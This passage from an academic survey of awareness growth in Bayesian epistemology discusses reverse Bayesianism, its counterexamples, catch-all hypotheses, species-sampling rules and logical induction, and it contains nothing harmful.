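The ratio of thriller to comedy has gone from 1:1 to about 1.6:1, although you haven't observed anything. To keep it at 1:1, you would have to give up an opinion that you have some reason to hold. You could lower your credence in "easy" to 0.5, despite what you think of the owner, or lower the probability of a thriller given easy language to 0.55, despite what you think about thrillers. The ratio rule requires some such adjustment, and the only reason for it is the old 0.5, which you reached before you had thought about difficulty.

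One reply is that Karni and Vierø never intended their rule for a case like this. In their model, old states split only when the agent discovers a new act, and the difficulty of a film's language is not an act. This restriction also excludes the surprise party, but a new act can have the same effect as the cinema owner. Suppose the student with a credence of 0.7 that university A would lead to a research job realises that she could also apply to C, in her home town. She has always known that nearly all of C's recent graduates found research jobs, but she had never connected this with her own prospects. She now has a credence of 0.9 that C would lead to a research job. She also thinks that success at either university depends on how many research jobs there are, so her credence that A would lead to one is 0.8 if C would and 0.3 if C would not. Her overall credence for A therefore rises from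 0.7 to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. Karni and Vierø's axioms forbid this change, but someone who finds it reasonable will reject the axiom responsible.

### Careless reasoning and changed meanings

A defender can also say that the filmgoer was careless. She already knew what the owner and thrillers were like, so she should have had a credence of 0.62 from the start. On this view, thinking about difficulty only helped her correct a mistake. Steele and Stefánsson agree that the owner's character was always a reason to expect a simple film, but they reply that the filmgoer could not draw the inference without considering language as one of the ways a film can be simple, which she had not done.

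How convincing this is depends on what counts as unawareness. Steele and Stefánsson include overlooked possibilities, and becoming aware of those is hard to distinguish from correcting an oversight. Someone who reserves the word for missing concepts can set the cinema example aside. But she can't dismiss every example as carelessness, because that would require rational agents to have thought of everything relevant in advance.

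*Dynamic Awareness* (2020) also gives a mathematical example, which doesn't depend on the owner's simple-mindedness or any other neglected fact. A mathematician becomes aware of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers, and learns nothing else. He may change his methods of proof and his beliefs about what is true, even though he hasn't learned that any event has occurred.

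Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, adds two examples from a quiz show. In the first, Jill has to say in which historical period Offa of Mercia ruled, and knows only that it was between the years 1 and 2000. She gives each period a credence proportional to its length. She then phones a friend, who doesn't know the answer but mentions that historians distinguish the early, high and late Middle Ages. This makes Jill think that the Middle Ages began in about 500, not 750 as she had assumed:

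| Period | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Antiquity | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Middle Ages | 0.325 | 0.45 |
| Early modern | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Modern | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The ratio of "Middle Ages" to "modern" rises from 3.25 to 4.5. In the second example, Jill thinks that the Treaty of Rapallo is equally likely to date from the 17th, 18th, 19th or 20th century. Her friend mentions that the League of Nations began in 1920 to promote international cooperation. Jill divides the 20th century at 1920, reasons that the League probably led to more treaties, and raises her credence in the 20th century. She is right about the century but for the wrong reason, since Germany and Soviet Russia signed the treaty in 1922, when neither belonged to the League.

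These are weaker counterexamples than the cinema case, because in each the friend tells Jill a fact and she may be responding to that fact. But Romanovskiy also uses them to distinguish the first case, where Jill keeps her method of assigning credences and corrects the lengths she puts into it, from the second, where she abandons the method. We can't tell from an agent's credences alone why she has them, so we can't tell which of her reasons will still hold once she conceives of a new possibility.

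Some defenders of the rule deny that the propositions compared before and after awareness grows are the same. After Einstein, they might say, "every observer measures the same speed of light" expresses a different proposition, one that includes relativistic versions of the claim. The ratio between the original propositions would then be unchanged. Steele and Stefánsson object that this is ad hoc and that the physicist sees herself as asking the same question about light as before. Moreover, if every growth in awareness replaced every proposition, there would be no old ratios to preserve, and the rule would place no constraint on how beliefs change.

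Other defenders of reverse Bayesianism hold that becoming aware of a new possibility leaves the old ratios unchanged, and that a separate learning step then changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find nothing in their examples that would prompt such a step.

### No line between affected and unaffected credences

Steele and Stefánsson trace the rule's failures to how the agent's possibilities change. In their model, she starts with a finite set of basic propositions. A possibility assigns "true" or "false" to each one, and she discards any assignment she considers inconsistent, such as one that makes the film both a thriller and a comedy, or neither. If "thriller" and "comedy" are her only basic propositions, this leaves two possibilities. When she adds "easy" and "hard", each possibility has to assign four values instead of two, so strictly speaking, neither of the old possibilities is still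 on her list. "Thriller" used to be true in one possibility and is now true in two.

In ordinary learning, the rigidity condition specifies which credences stay fixed and which may change. Steele and Stefánsson argue that no such division exists when awareness grows, because a new basic proposition changes how every old one relates to the rest. If they are right, the advice to change only the credences that awareness growth affects has no definite meaning.

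Steele and Stefánsson consider one way of drawing the line anyway, which they call Awareness Rigidity. It has the form of Bradley's formula, P⁺(A | O) = P(A), with O defined as the narrowest proposition in the new algebra that used to cover every case. When the filmgoer thinks of dramas, O is "thriller or comedy". In the surprise-party table, O covers the first three rows, and the condition holds. After a refinement, however, O still covers every case, so P⁺(A | O) is just P⁺(A). The condition then requires every old credence to stay unchanged, so the filmgoer cannot move from 0.5 to 0.62. They reject the condition for refinement and leave open whether a rational agent can ever violate it in an expansion.

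Their model explains why a change in the ratios shouldn't be surprising, but it doesn't show that the old and new possibilities have no stable relation. An easy thriller and a hard thriller are both thrillers, so the old and new lists correspond even though they have no members in common. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, uses this correspondence to state the rule for refinement. Every detailed state projects onto the coarser state it elaborates, and the new credences in all the elaborations of a state must add up to the old credence in it. A defender can therefore say precisely which credences should stay fixed. Even without the model, the cinema example shows that these credences should sometimes change.

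### Two cases with the same structure

Steele and Stefánsson themselves suggest keeping the rule only for cases in which new ideas do not favour one side. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, uses a pair of examples to argue that no plausible restriction gives the right results.

In the first, you are staying with Bob, whose landlord lives in the same flat. You hear someone singing in the shower and give "landlord" and "Bob" 0.5 each. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so you also give "a tenant" 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. If the ratio between "Bob" and "a tenant" has to stay at 1:1, as it does under the rule, you must give the other tenant a credence of 0, even though you have just thought of the possibility.

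The same problem arises if the rule covers only propositions that exclude each other, and so no longer compares "Bob" with "a tenant", which can both be true. "Landlord" and "a tenant" exclude each other and cover every case, so they must stay at 0.5 each. "Landlord" and "Bob" also exclude each other, so "Bob" must stay at 0.5 too, which leaves 0 for the other tenant.

Steele and Stefánsson's restriction does better here. Let N be the proposition that at least one of the new basic propositions is true. They count the growth in awareness as evidentially irrelevant to A and B if N excludes both of them, or if

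P⁺(A | N) / P⁺(B | N) = P(A) / P(B),

and they apply the ratio rule only to pairs that pass this test. In the flat, N is "the other tenant is singing", which excludes both the landlord and Bob. You must therefore keep those two equal, but you may raise "a tenant" relative to "landlord". You could give the landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4 and the other tenant 0.2, which seems reasonable.

Mahtani's second example has the same structure. Someone is about to toss a ten-pence coin that you know is fair, and you think the tails side always shows a lion. You give "heads", "tails" and "lion" a credence of 0.5 each. You then become aware that some ten-pence coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. N is now "the coin lands with Stonehenge face up", which excludes both "heads" and "lion", so the restricted rule requires you to keep your credences in those two equal. If you give Stonehenge 0.2, you must give heads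 and the lion 0.4 each, which makes tails more likely than heads. But discovering a new design gives you no reason to doubt that the coin is fair. The credence you give Stonehenge should come entirely from the lion, as in the last row below.

| | Landlord or heads | Bob or lion | Other tenant or Stonehenge | Tenant or tails, in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, before | 0.5 | 0.5 | none | 0.5 |
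| Flat, after | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Coin, before | 0.5 | 0.5 | none | 0.5 |
| Coin, after | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The two "before" rows are identical, and so are the logical relations between the propositions. Yet you should keep the ratio of landlord to Bob in the flat case and the ratio of heads to tails in the coin case. A restriction that depends only on the old credences and the logical relations applies in the same way to both cases, so it is wrong about at least one.

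The restriction also helps little in the cinema example. The new basic propositions there are "easy" and "hard", so N is "easy or hard", which covers every case. The second half of the test then depends only on whether the ratio of thriller to comedy is the same as before, so the restricted rule amounts to the claim that the ratio should stay the same if it does stay the same.

Applying the rule only to states does not avoid Mahtani's problem either. If the old states in the coin case are "heads" and "tails", Stonehenge refines "tails", and the rule gives the right answer. If they are "heads" and "lion", Stonehenge is an expansion, and the rule gives the wrong answer. Before you thought of Stonehenge, you had no reason to prefer either description, because they were equivalent as far as you were aware.

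Mahtani concludes that the earlier credences leave out part of your state of mind. She imagines that the singer turns out to be the other tenant, who shouts to the landlord about the water. You would be only mildly surprised if this were your first visit and the flat looked like shared accommodation, but astonished if Bob and his landlord were old friends of yours whose flat you knew well. You had not consciously considered another tenant in either case, so Mahtani infers from this difference that you already had some attitude towards the possibility, in the form of a disposition to react to it. She thinks that such attitudes, together with your conscious ones, settle how your credences should change.

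This helps with flats and coins, where you have relevant background knowledge. You know that a coin's fairness has nothing to do with its engraving and that flats often have several tenants. But Mahtani does not try to extend the account to radically new concepts, and a nineteenth-century physicist probably had no settled disposition to be more or less surprised by special relativity. Her account also doesn't provide a rule, and to apply it you would have to know what attitudes you had towards a possibility before you thought of it.

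### Choosing what counts as the same proposition

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, accepts that Mahtani's cases defeat the rule as it stands but thinks it can be reformulated. He divides awareness growth into two stages. In awareness revision, the agent works out her new set of propositions and decides which of them correspond to the old ones. In belief extension, she assigns credences to the new set. Reverse Bayesianism is a proposal about belief extension, so on his view its inputs are not settled until awareness revision is complete.

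Romanovskiy explains an earlier version of this idea of Roussos's, which uses a mathematical map called an embedding. An embedding h assigns to each old proposition exactly one new proposition, never the same one twice, and it preserves "and" and "or". It need not preserve "not", because the negation of an old proposition may cover more cases than it used to. Romanovskiy combines the map with the ratio rule, so that for old propositions A and B with positive credences,

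P⁺(h(A)) / P⁺(h(B)) = P(A) / P(B).

The same rule then gives the right answer in both of Mahtani's cases, because the mapping differs between them. In the flat, "Bob" and "a tenant" were equivalent, and you map both to the new proposition "Bob". The ratio of landlord to Bob stays at 1:1, and the other tenant takes credence from each of them equally. With the coin, "lion" and "tails" were equivalent, and you map both to the new proposition "tails", which covers the lion and Stonehenge, so heads and tails stay at 0.5 each.

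It does so only because you chose the right map. The definition of an embedding doesn't require you to map the old proposition to the narrower new one in the flat example and to the wider one in the coin example. Romanovskiy shows that even when two basic propositions become three, several embeddings are possible, and he relies on the meanings of the propositions to choose among them. If you had mapped "lion" and "tails" to "lion", the rule would have made the coin look biased again.

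Roussos does not claim that his model determines this choice. He proposes that agents should identify propositions conservatively, preserving whatever earlier reasoning about the structure of their awareness the new idea has not disturbed. He spells this out for a special case. The proposal seems to work for the coin. The thought of Stonehenge disturbs your belief that the tails side always shows a lion, but not your reasoning that the coin has two equally likely sides. The flat is less clear. The thought of another tenant disturbs your belief that Bob is the only one, but which ratio you should keep depends on how you had divided your credence. If you had divided it between two people, you should keep the ratio of landlord to Bob, and if between two roles, the ratio of landlord to tenant. You can't tell which you did from the credences alone, and you may never have considered the question.

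In Mahtani's cases, the two stages save the ratio rule by moving the difficulty into awareness revision. This is progress because it separates what the old propositions meant from how credible they are. But the rule loses much of its appeal, because it no longer determines the answer from the old credences.

The two stages help less with the cinema owner's case. The natural map takes "thriller" to "easy or hard thriller" and "comedy" to "easy or hard comedy". The ratio would then have to stay at 1:1, so a credence of 0.62 in "easy or hard thriller" would still break the rule. No other map that takes thrillers to thrillers and comedies to comedies would preserve the ratio either. In that table, a proposition about thrillers can have a credence of 0.56, 0.06 or 0.62, and one about comedies can have 0.24, 0.14 or 0.38, so the two are never equal. Romanovskiy considers a similar move in the quiz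 examples, mapping the old "Middle Ages" to only part of the new one so that Jill may give the rest whatever credence she likes. He rejects it because it treats an obvious refinement as an expansion merely to save the rule.

He still wants to keep the rule. He thinks that agents should follow it unless they have a reason to break it, and should treat a break as a sign that they framed their original problem badly. Jill's new view of the Middle Ages requires only new starting credences. But when she thinks of the League of Nations, she changes her method, so she might look up other landmarks of international cooperation before settling on any credences. This is sensible advice, but Jill must already have judged that the old ratios are wrong before she can learn anything from breaking the rule.

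### The economists' objection

The economists Chambers and Hayashi (2018) object to Karni and Vierø's theory, though they do not argue that the ratios ought to change. They prove that when a new consequence appears, the theory permits any reversal in the agent's preferences between her available acts, even if an observer knows exactly how she ranks the consequences.

The student who discovers private-sector jobs could switch to university B if she liked them far better than research jobs or if she disliked them. In her earlier figures, a research job has a utility of 1, a teaching job has a utility of 0, and the new states have a total credence of 0.2. The old states then contribute 0.56 to the expected utility of A and 0.48 to that of B. Let u be the utility of a private-sector job.

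- Suppose the whole 0.2 goes to the state in which A leads to a private-sector job and B to a research job. A is then worth 0.56 + 0.2u and B is worth 0.68, so she switches to B if u is below 0.6.
- Suppose it all goes to the state in which A leads to a teaching job and B to a private-sector job. A is then worth 0.56 and B is worth 0.48 + 0.2u, so she switches to B if u is above 0.4.

Every value of u meets at least one of these conditions, so the theory allows her to switch from A to B whatever she thinks of private-sector work. It also allows her to stay with A.

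Schipper says this criticism applies to the particular structure of Karni and Vierø's state space, not to reverse Bayesianism. The example partly supports him. The student can switch to B because she can put her credence on whichever of the five new states favours it. If the only new state were one in which both universities led to private-sector jobs, A and B would each gain 0.2u and she would still choose A. A different state space can therefore remove the reversals without changing the ratio rule, but the rule cannot determine which state space to use.

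Schipper himself notes that the rule seems to require great confidence in the agent's old credences, and he sees no obvious reason for her to stand by them when the list of possibilities behind them has turned out to be incomplete. He considers what can happen if she is unsure which credences to have. In a version of his example, the filmgoer is 90% confident in an assignment that makes thrillers and comedies equally likely, and 10% confident in one that makes thrillers twice as likely as comedies. She adopts the assignment she is most confident in, so her ratio of thrillers to comedies is 1:1. Then she thinks of easy and hard language. She can extend the first assignment in ten ways, and she divides her 90% equally among them, giving each 9%. She sees only one way to extend the second, which keeps its 10%. That extension is now the most probable single assignment, so she adopts it and her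 ratio becomes 2:1.

Each extension preserves the ratio of the assignment it came from, and her total confidence in each original assignment, summed over its extensions, stays the same. An observer would still see her break the rule, because she adopts the single most probable assignment. If she averaged over the assignments instead, her credence in a thriller would be 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.52, both before and after she conceives the new possibility. Schipper accepts that his result can be read either as a critique of reverse Bayesianism or as a generalization of it, in which a new idea may lead an agent to discard her original credences. He thinks this freedom suits ideas that transform how someone sees the world, and that the ordinary rule suits less dramatic discoveries.

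## Reserving probability for possibilities not yet conceived

The filmgoer had no probability left for dramas because she had given "thriller or comedy" a credence of 1. A more cautious filmgoer could reserve 1/4 for "some other genre", a catch-all for any genre she hasn't thought of, and divide the other 3/4 among her four cells in the old proportions. When she thinks of dramas, she moves 1/6 from the reserve to dramas and leaves 1/12 for genres she still hasn't thought of.

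| | No reserve | With a reserve | After she thinks of dramas |
|---|---|---|---|
| French thriller | 1/6 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| French comedy | 1/6 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| German thriller | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| German comedy | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Drama | none | none | 1/6 |
| Some other genre | none | 1/4 | 1/12 |

On this description, her list covered every case from the start. "Drama" splits the cell "some other genre", just as "easy language" split "French thriller", so the expansion is now a refinement. Conditionalization also now works when the cautious filmgoer learns that the film is neither a thriller nor a comedy, raising her credence in "some other genre" to 1.

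Conditionalization doesn't require her to move 1/6 rather than some other amount, but the ratio rule does explain why her old credences don't change. Romanovskiy shows that they must stay the same if the catch-all counts as one of the old possibilities. The five old possibilities still cover every case after she thinks of dramas, so their credences still add up to 1. If the ratios between them also stay the same, so does each credence.

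In 1992 the philosopher John Earman made two complaints about this procedure. The first is that the reserve shrinks with each new possibility. If the filmgoer gives each new genre half of what is left, the first gets 1/8 and the tenth gets 1/4,096, so the tenth has little chance of ever becoming the most probable. His second complaint is that some new theories should reduce credence in their rivals, as special relativity did for the theories of Hendrik Lorentz and Max Abraham. Under this procedure, naming a new possibility leaves the probabilities of the old ones unchanged. Later evidence could still lower them by ordinary conditionalization, if the agent knows how to apply such evidence to a list that includes a catch-all.

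### Evidence for or against "none of the above"

Suppose the cautious filmgoer hasn't yet thought of dramas when she hears tense music through the cinema wall. Her credence is 3/8 in "thriller", 3/8 in "comedy" and 1/4 in "some other genre". She thinks such music has probability 0.6 if the film is a thriller and 0.1 if it is a comedy. Let x be its probability if the film belongs to some other genre. Her new credence in a thriller should be

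(3/8 × 0.6) / (3/8 × 0.6 + 3/8 × 0.1 + 1/4 × x) = 0.225 / (0.2625 + 0.25x).

This is 0.86 if x is 0 and 0.44 if x is 1. A hypothesis's likelihood is the probability of the evidence given that hypothesis. The filmgoer can't finish her calculation without a likelihood for genres she has never heard of.

A catch-all hypothesis sometimes has a known likelihood. In an example that Romanovskiy takes from the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush, the hypothesis is that Mary is pregnant and the evidence is a positive test. The only alternative is that she isn't pregnant, and the test's false positive rate gives the likelihood. But nobody can calculate how probable some rare particle decay is under the alternatives to the Standard Model of particle physics, because nobody knows what most of those alternatives are.

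Michael Strevens, another philosopher of science, raises and quickly dismisses the idea of giving the catch-all the average likelihood of the known theories. Romanovskiy uses special relativity to show why this fails. Special relativity gives probability 1 to the claim that all observers moving at constant speeds measure the same speed of light, and the average over earlier theories was lower. A physicist who used that average just before special relativity was proposed, when it was still part of the catch-all, would have misjudged the evidence for it.

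### Open-minded Bayesianism

Abner Shimony, who pioneered the use of catch-alls in Bayesian philosophy of science in 1970, thought that nobody should give them a prior probability. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) develops a similar idea into open-minded Bayesianism. The agent keeps a catch-all on her list of theories but leaves both its prior and its likelihood indefinite. When somebody proposes a new theory, she splits the catch-all into that theory and a smaller catch-all, and keeps the ratios between the old theories' probabilities unchanged.

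Romanovskiy works through their main example, in which a hygiene inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests them for salmonella. She thinks each dish has a 0.2 probability of testing positive if the restaurant is breaking the rules and 0.01 if it is following them. She considers these two hypotheses equally likely, so each has a prior of (1 − r)/2, where r is the unspecified prior of the catch-all.

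All five dishes test positive. The probability of this result was 0.2<sup>5</sup> = 0.00032 if the restaurant was breaking the rules, and 0.01<sup>5</sup>, or one in ten billion, if it was following them. Breaking the rules is now 3.2 million times as likely as following them, whatever the value of r. The inspector still can't say how likely the restaurant is to have broken the rules, since that depends on r and on the likelihood of the catch-all. Because the result was so improbable under both hypotheses, she starts looking for another explanation.

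It occurs to her that her testing kit may be contaminated, which would make every dish test positive. She takes this hypothesis out of the catch-all, gives it the prior she would have given it if it had been on her list before the meal, and conditionalizes on the five results she already has. If contamination and rule-breaking have the same prior, contamination ends up 1/0.00032 = 3,125 times as likely as rule-breaking.

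Going back to assign a prior in this way lets old evidence support a new hypothesis. A physicist could treat general relativity as the inspector treats contamination, and count the long-known anomaly in Mercury's orbit as evidence for it. The method also answers Earman's complaints. The inspector never fixed the size of the reserve, so it can't dwindle, and she scales down the old priors each time she adds a hypothesis, so a good new hypothesis can become more probable than any of the old ones.

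But the inspector learns only how the named hypotheses compare with one another. Before she thought of contamination, the ratio was 3.2 million to one in favour of rule-breaking, yet both hypotheses could still have been almost certainly false. In defence of Wenmackers and Romeijn, Romanovskiy cites Thomas Kuhn and Wesley Salmon's view that scientists only choose between available theories. That may be enough for a scientist deciding which theory to work on, but an inspector deciding whether to close a restaurant needs to know how likely it is that the owner broke the rules.

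It is also unclear how much the catch-all contributes. Richard Bradley, who defends the ratio rule without a catch-all, reaches a similar conclusion in the inspector example, though he uses different priors and counts only the last three tests as evidence. He finds contamination 20 times as likely as rule-breaking and gives every hypothesis a definite probability. But he regards these probabilities as relative to what the agent is aware of, so they may mean no more than Wenmackers and Romeijn's ratios do.

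### Whether an open-minded agent finds the truth

If a standard Bayesian gives the true hypothesis a positive prior, her predictions are guaranteed to eventually merge with those of that hypothesis. Sterkenburg and de Heide's *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's proposal for open-minded Bayesians does not preserve this guarantee, even after someone has proposed the true hypothesis.

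The threat comes from hypotheses made to fit data already in hand. Suppose a coin is fair, and the agent has included that hypothesis from the beginning. After 20 tosses, somebody suggests that the coin was bound to produce exactly those 20 results and will land heads from now on. This new hypothesis gives the results probability 1, while fairness gives them a probability of about one in a million. Even if the agent's prior for the new hypothesis is only a thousandth of her prior for fairness, she ends up considering it about a thousand times as likely as fairness. The next tail refutes it, but somebody can then offer another hypothesis of the same kind, and this can go on forever.

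A standard Bayesian could also list all these rivals. But she has to divide a total probability of 1 among them in advance, so her priors for successive rivals must shrink towards 0. The open-minded agent chooses each prior when the rival appears, so she can give every new rival an equally high prior.

Sterkenburg and de Heide offer a "forward-looking" form of open-minded Bayesianism that does preserve a version of the guarantee. In the coin example, the agent could protect herself by ignoring, for each hypothesis, any data that came in before it was proposed. But then Mercury's orbit would not count as evidence for general relativity, nor would the five positive tests count as evidence for contamination.

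### The case for treating all awareness growth as refinement

Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that a catch-all is too obscure to have a definite probability. De Canson defends the reserve more thoroughly in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*. She denies that catch-alls are defective and argues that orthodox Bayesians have been using them all along.

De Canson uses "orthodoxy" to mean the probability rules and conditionalization, together with a view about what the mathematics represents. Credence 1 represents absolute certainty, and the tautology at the top of the algebra represents what is necessarily true. It is not necessarily true that every film is a thriller or a comedy, so "thriller or comedy" is not the tautology. An algebra is closed under "not", so anyone whose algebra contains "thriller or comedy" also has the catch-all "neither a thriller nor a comedy", even if they never think of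 dramas. On de Canson's account, the catch-all is already there for the same reason that anyone who can consider whether it will rain can consider whether it won't. Most writers on the subject suppose instead that Bayesians add it only to make room for later discoveries.

The usual objection to giving a catch-all a probability is that nobody can say what it contains, so nobody can judge how the evidence bears on it. De Canson answers with the case of someone who is about to unwrap a book and has thought only of novels and poetry. If the friend who gave it loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to expect something else, without knowing what. A physicist who takes the long history of abandoned theories seriously has a similar reason to expect that today's theories will be abandoned too.

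She also doubts that obscurity distinguishes catch-alls from other propositions. Someone with no training in physics who hears that the candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity understands them no better than "something else", yet nobody would call them catch-alls. Ordinary propositions can also be hard to assess. If the friend has never mentioned novels or poetry, the recipient may find it easier to judge how likely "something else" is than to judge which of the two genres is more likely. These replies show that some catch-alls have reasonable probabilities. They are less helpful for finding the likelihood of a particular observation given a catch-all, such as the particle decay, because someone can expect the Standard Model to fail without being able to calculate what its successor would predict.

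If a catch-all is a proposition like any other, every case of awareness growth is a refinement. When the recipient thinks of short stories, she splits "something else" into "short stories" and "something else still". De Canson describes this as an increase in discernment, since the recipient can now tell apart possibilities that she used to lump together. Every old proposition survives in the new algebra, so it is clear which new proposition corresponds to each old one.

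This would help with Mahtani's examples of the coin and the flat. On de Canson's view, "tails" always included a cell for tails with some other design. When you conceive of a Stonehenge design, it takes its credence from that cell, so heads and tails both stay at 0.5. In the flat example, the extra cell is for some other tenant. But the solution only works if you had already given these cells some credence, and Mahtani described someone who had never considered them.

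The refinement view also doesn't settle what the new credences should be. De Canson separates how to represent awareness growth from which rules govern it, and her argument addresses the representation. The filmgoer who thinks of easy and hard language, and becomes more confident of a thriller as a result, is refining her algebra on every account, but she still breaks the ratio rule.

### Whose possibilities the algebra lists

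De Canson points out that Steele and Stefánsson call the refinement view "far more elegant" than their own. They don't adopt it because they want to model the agent's own perspective, and the agent has no idea how to specify what the catch-all contains. The original filmgoer was not considering a third kind of film that she couldn't describe. Giving her a credence of 1/4 in "some other genre" wrongly implies that she would hedge her plans against unfamiliar films. Steele and Stefánsson do allow a "subjective catch-all" for people who expect their awareness to grow, but they don't intend it to cover everything that the known possibilities logically leave out.

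De Canson thinks this kind of concession is awkward for her opponents, because they need a catch-all to describe the physicist who expects a better theory, and they can't use one if catch-alls are defective. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks catch-alls can never have probabilities, but it doesn't answer the complaint about perspective. Steele and Stefánsson can include a catch-all when the agent has one in mind and leave it out when she doesn't. De Canson's derivation won't persuade them either, since it assumes that the top of the algebra represents what is necessarily true, and they take it to represent the possibilities the agent is aware of.

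Romanovskiy also starts from the agent's perspective, and concludes that a catch-all is permissible but not always required. He imagines Liudmila wondering where she will eat on an anniversary date, having thought only of Indonesian, Surinamese and Italian restaurants. Strevens suggests that she has a reason to include a catch-all, because without one she is committed to taking terrible bets, such as one that costs her everything she owns if she goes anywhere else and pays nothing if she doesn't. Romanovskiy replies that the offer itself would make her think of other restaurants, and she could then refuse. This reply deals with bets that someone has to describe to her, but ordinary choices can carry the same risk without prompting her to think of other restaurants. For example, she might leave her allergy tablets at home because none of the three cuisines would give her trouble.

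Romanovskiy also answers an earlier argument of de Canson's, from 2020. She held that an agent should never give a credence of 0 or 1 to a proposition that only observation can settle and that the agent's evidence doesn't include. By this argument, Liudmila should reserve some probability for other possibilities, because she hasn't observed that she will go to one of the three kinds of restaurant. Romanovskiy replies that she has only assumed this for now, and that a credence of 1 needn't mean she has settled the matter permanently. On his account, Liudmila can therefore do without a catch-all, but only because he gives up the orthodox reading of credence 1 as certainty.

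### How large the reserve should be

Anyone who reserves probability for possibilities not yet conceived must decide how much to reserve. Patrick Maher proposed in 1995 that scientists could refer to future theories by the order in which they will appear, and have opinions about whether the next one will be true or simpler than its predecessors. Romanovskiy doubts that anyone has an opinion about the seventh theory from now, since a person offered a bet on it might always say that she has no idea.

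Past surprises can help people judge how much probability to reserve for possibilities they have not yet conceived. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin argued in 2013 that people who have become aware of new events before should infer that there may be more to come (described in Schipper 2022, *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*). The strength of that inference depends on the subject. Romanovskiy accepts that the history of physics supports a large reserve for new theories of matter, but he sees no comparable basis for one in the debate over whether syphilis was native to Europe or came from the Americas.

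Economists have also built this expectation into reverse Bayesianism. Schipper reports that Karni and Vierø (2017) extended their theory to "awareness of unawareness", in which agents have beliefs about becoming aware of further consequences, and that Vierø (2021) extended this work to decisions over time.

Statisticians have a more exact way to learn from past surprises. It comes from the problem of predicting whether a naturalist's next specimen will belong to a species she has never seen. She can have a credence about whether the next butterfly will be of a species new to her, or whether the fifth will be the same species as the second. These propositions identify a species only by when it appears, so she can consider them even though she can't have a credence about a particular species she has never conceived of.

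Suppose she thinks that the order of her catches doesn't matter, so that catching two of one species and then one of another is as likely as catching one and then two of another. She also rules out no pattern of catches in advance. Her probability for a new species depends only on how many species and how many butterflies she has caught. Her probability for a known species depends only on how often she has caught it and on the total catch. Zabell proved in 1997 that her predictions must then follow a rule with two parameters, α and θ. After T butterflies from k species,

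P(the next is a new species) = (αk + θ) / (T + θ),

and for a species she has caught n times,

P(the next belongs to that species) = (n − α) / (T + θ).

Here α is at least 0 and less than 1, and θ is greater than −α. A higher θ means she expected more novelty from the start, and a higher α means each new species makes her expect more new species. If α = 1/2 and θ = 1, and her first ten butterflies are six of species A, three of B and one of C, then her probability that the next will be a new species is (1.5 + 1)/11, or about 0.23. The table gives her other predictions and shows how they change after the eleventh butterfly.

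| Next butterfly | After ten | If the eleventh is a new species, D | If the eleventh is another A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.458 | 0.542 |
| B | 0.227 | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| C | 0.045 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| D | none | 0.042 | none |
| A new species | 0.227 | 0.250 | 0.208 |

Finding D raises her reserve from 0.227 to 0.25, so Earman's complaint that each discovery uses up some of the reserve doesn't apply here. The increase depends on α. Augustus De Morgan published the oldest rule of this kind in 1838. In his rule α is 0 and θ is 1, so the reserve falls from 1/11 to 1/12 whatever she catches. Under either rule, discovering D leaves the ratio of A to B unchanged, as reverse Bayesianism requires. She needs no separate rule for this, because she is only conditionalizing on what she has caught.

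Schipper derives these predictions from preferences between bets, much as Karni and Vierø derived the ratio rule, and shows how to infer the parameters from a person's choices. If α is 0, a single choice is enough. For example, after catching one butterfly, the naturalist might value a bet that pays $1 if the second is a new species as much as a sure payment of 75 cents. If she is risk-neutral, then θ/(1 + θ) = 0.75, so θ is 3.

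He also finds that the symmetry assumption about the order of catches doesn't guarantee the ratio rule without the further conditions. Theo Kuipers's 1973 rule lacks this symmetry and breaks the ratio rule, because each new species shifts the odds between two known species towards the more common one.

This approach suits a naturalist who keeps sampling in the same way and treats every new species alike. As Schipper notes, her beliefs are only about whether something new will occur, not what it will be like, so no discovery can disrupt them. A nineteenth-century physicist might have used such a formula to decide how much credence to reserve for new theories, but it would not have helped her work out what special relativity, once she had heard of it, implied for her older opinions about light.

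## Whether a language fixed in advance leaves room for new ideas

A new idea can give the filmgoer a question, a method of prediction or a word that she lacked. She may never have asked whether tonight's film lasts more than three hours, although she has all the words she needs to ask. She may have guessed the genre every week without noticing that the owner shows thrillers on Fridays. Or she may lack the concept of film noir, so that nothing she can say means "the film is a noir".

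An agent has no credence in a proposition she has never considered or in one she lacks the words to express, so both leave the same gap in her algebra. The two gaps differ in logical induction, whose designers choose a formal language before the first day and never add a symbol to it. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote about unproved mathematics and did not discuss unawareness, so applying their theorems to these cases goes beyond what they did.

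### Questions nobody has asked

Garrabrant and colleagues compare a reasoner's beliefs to a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence in the language and a column for every day. On day n the reasoner fills in column n. In the algorithm they construct, each column contains prices for only finitely many sentences, and every other sentence has a price of 0 by default. The spreadsheet separates what the reasoner already believes from what she could work out. Most people know that "1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even" is true, but they have to count if the sentence contains a long string of ones.

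A sentence's price can rise from the default of 0 when a trader starts buying shares in it. Suppose nobody has traded in a sentence by day 39, and a trader who joins on day 40 buys 0.3 − p shares at price p. If nobody else trades in it, its price soon rises to about 0.3, where the trader stops buying. Conditionalization could never produce this change, because it only rescales old credences.

The default price of 0 blurs the difference between having a credence of 0 and having no credence. An agent whose credence in a proposition is 0 would give away tickets on it, because she is sure they are worthless, whereas an agent with no credence has no price to quote. A logical inductor officially gives away tickets on every sentence it has not yet priced. This is safe because the algorithm examines the active traders' orders before it sets the day's prices, and a sentence keeps its default price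 only while those traders have nothing significant to gain by buying it.

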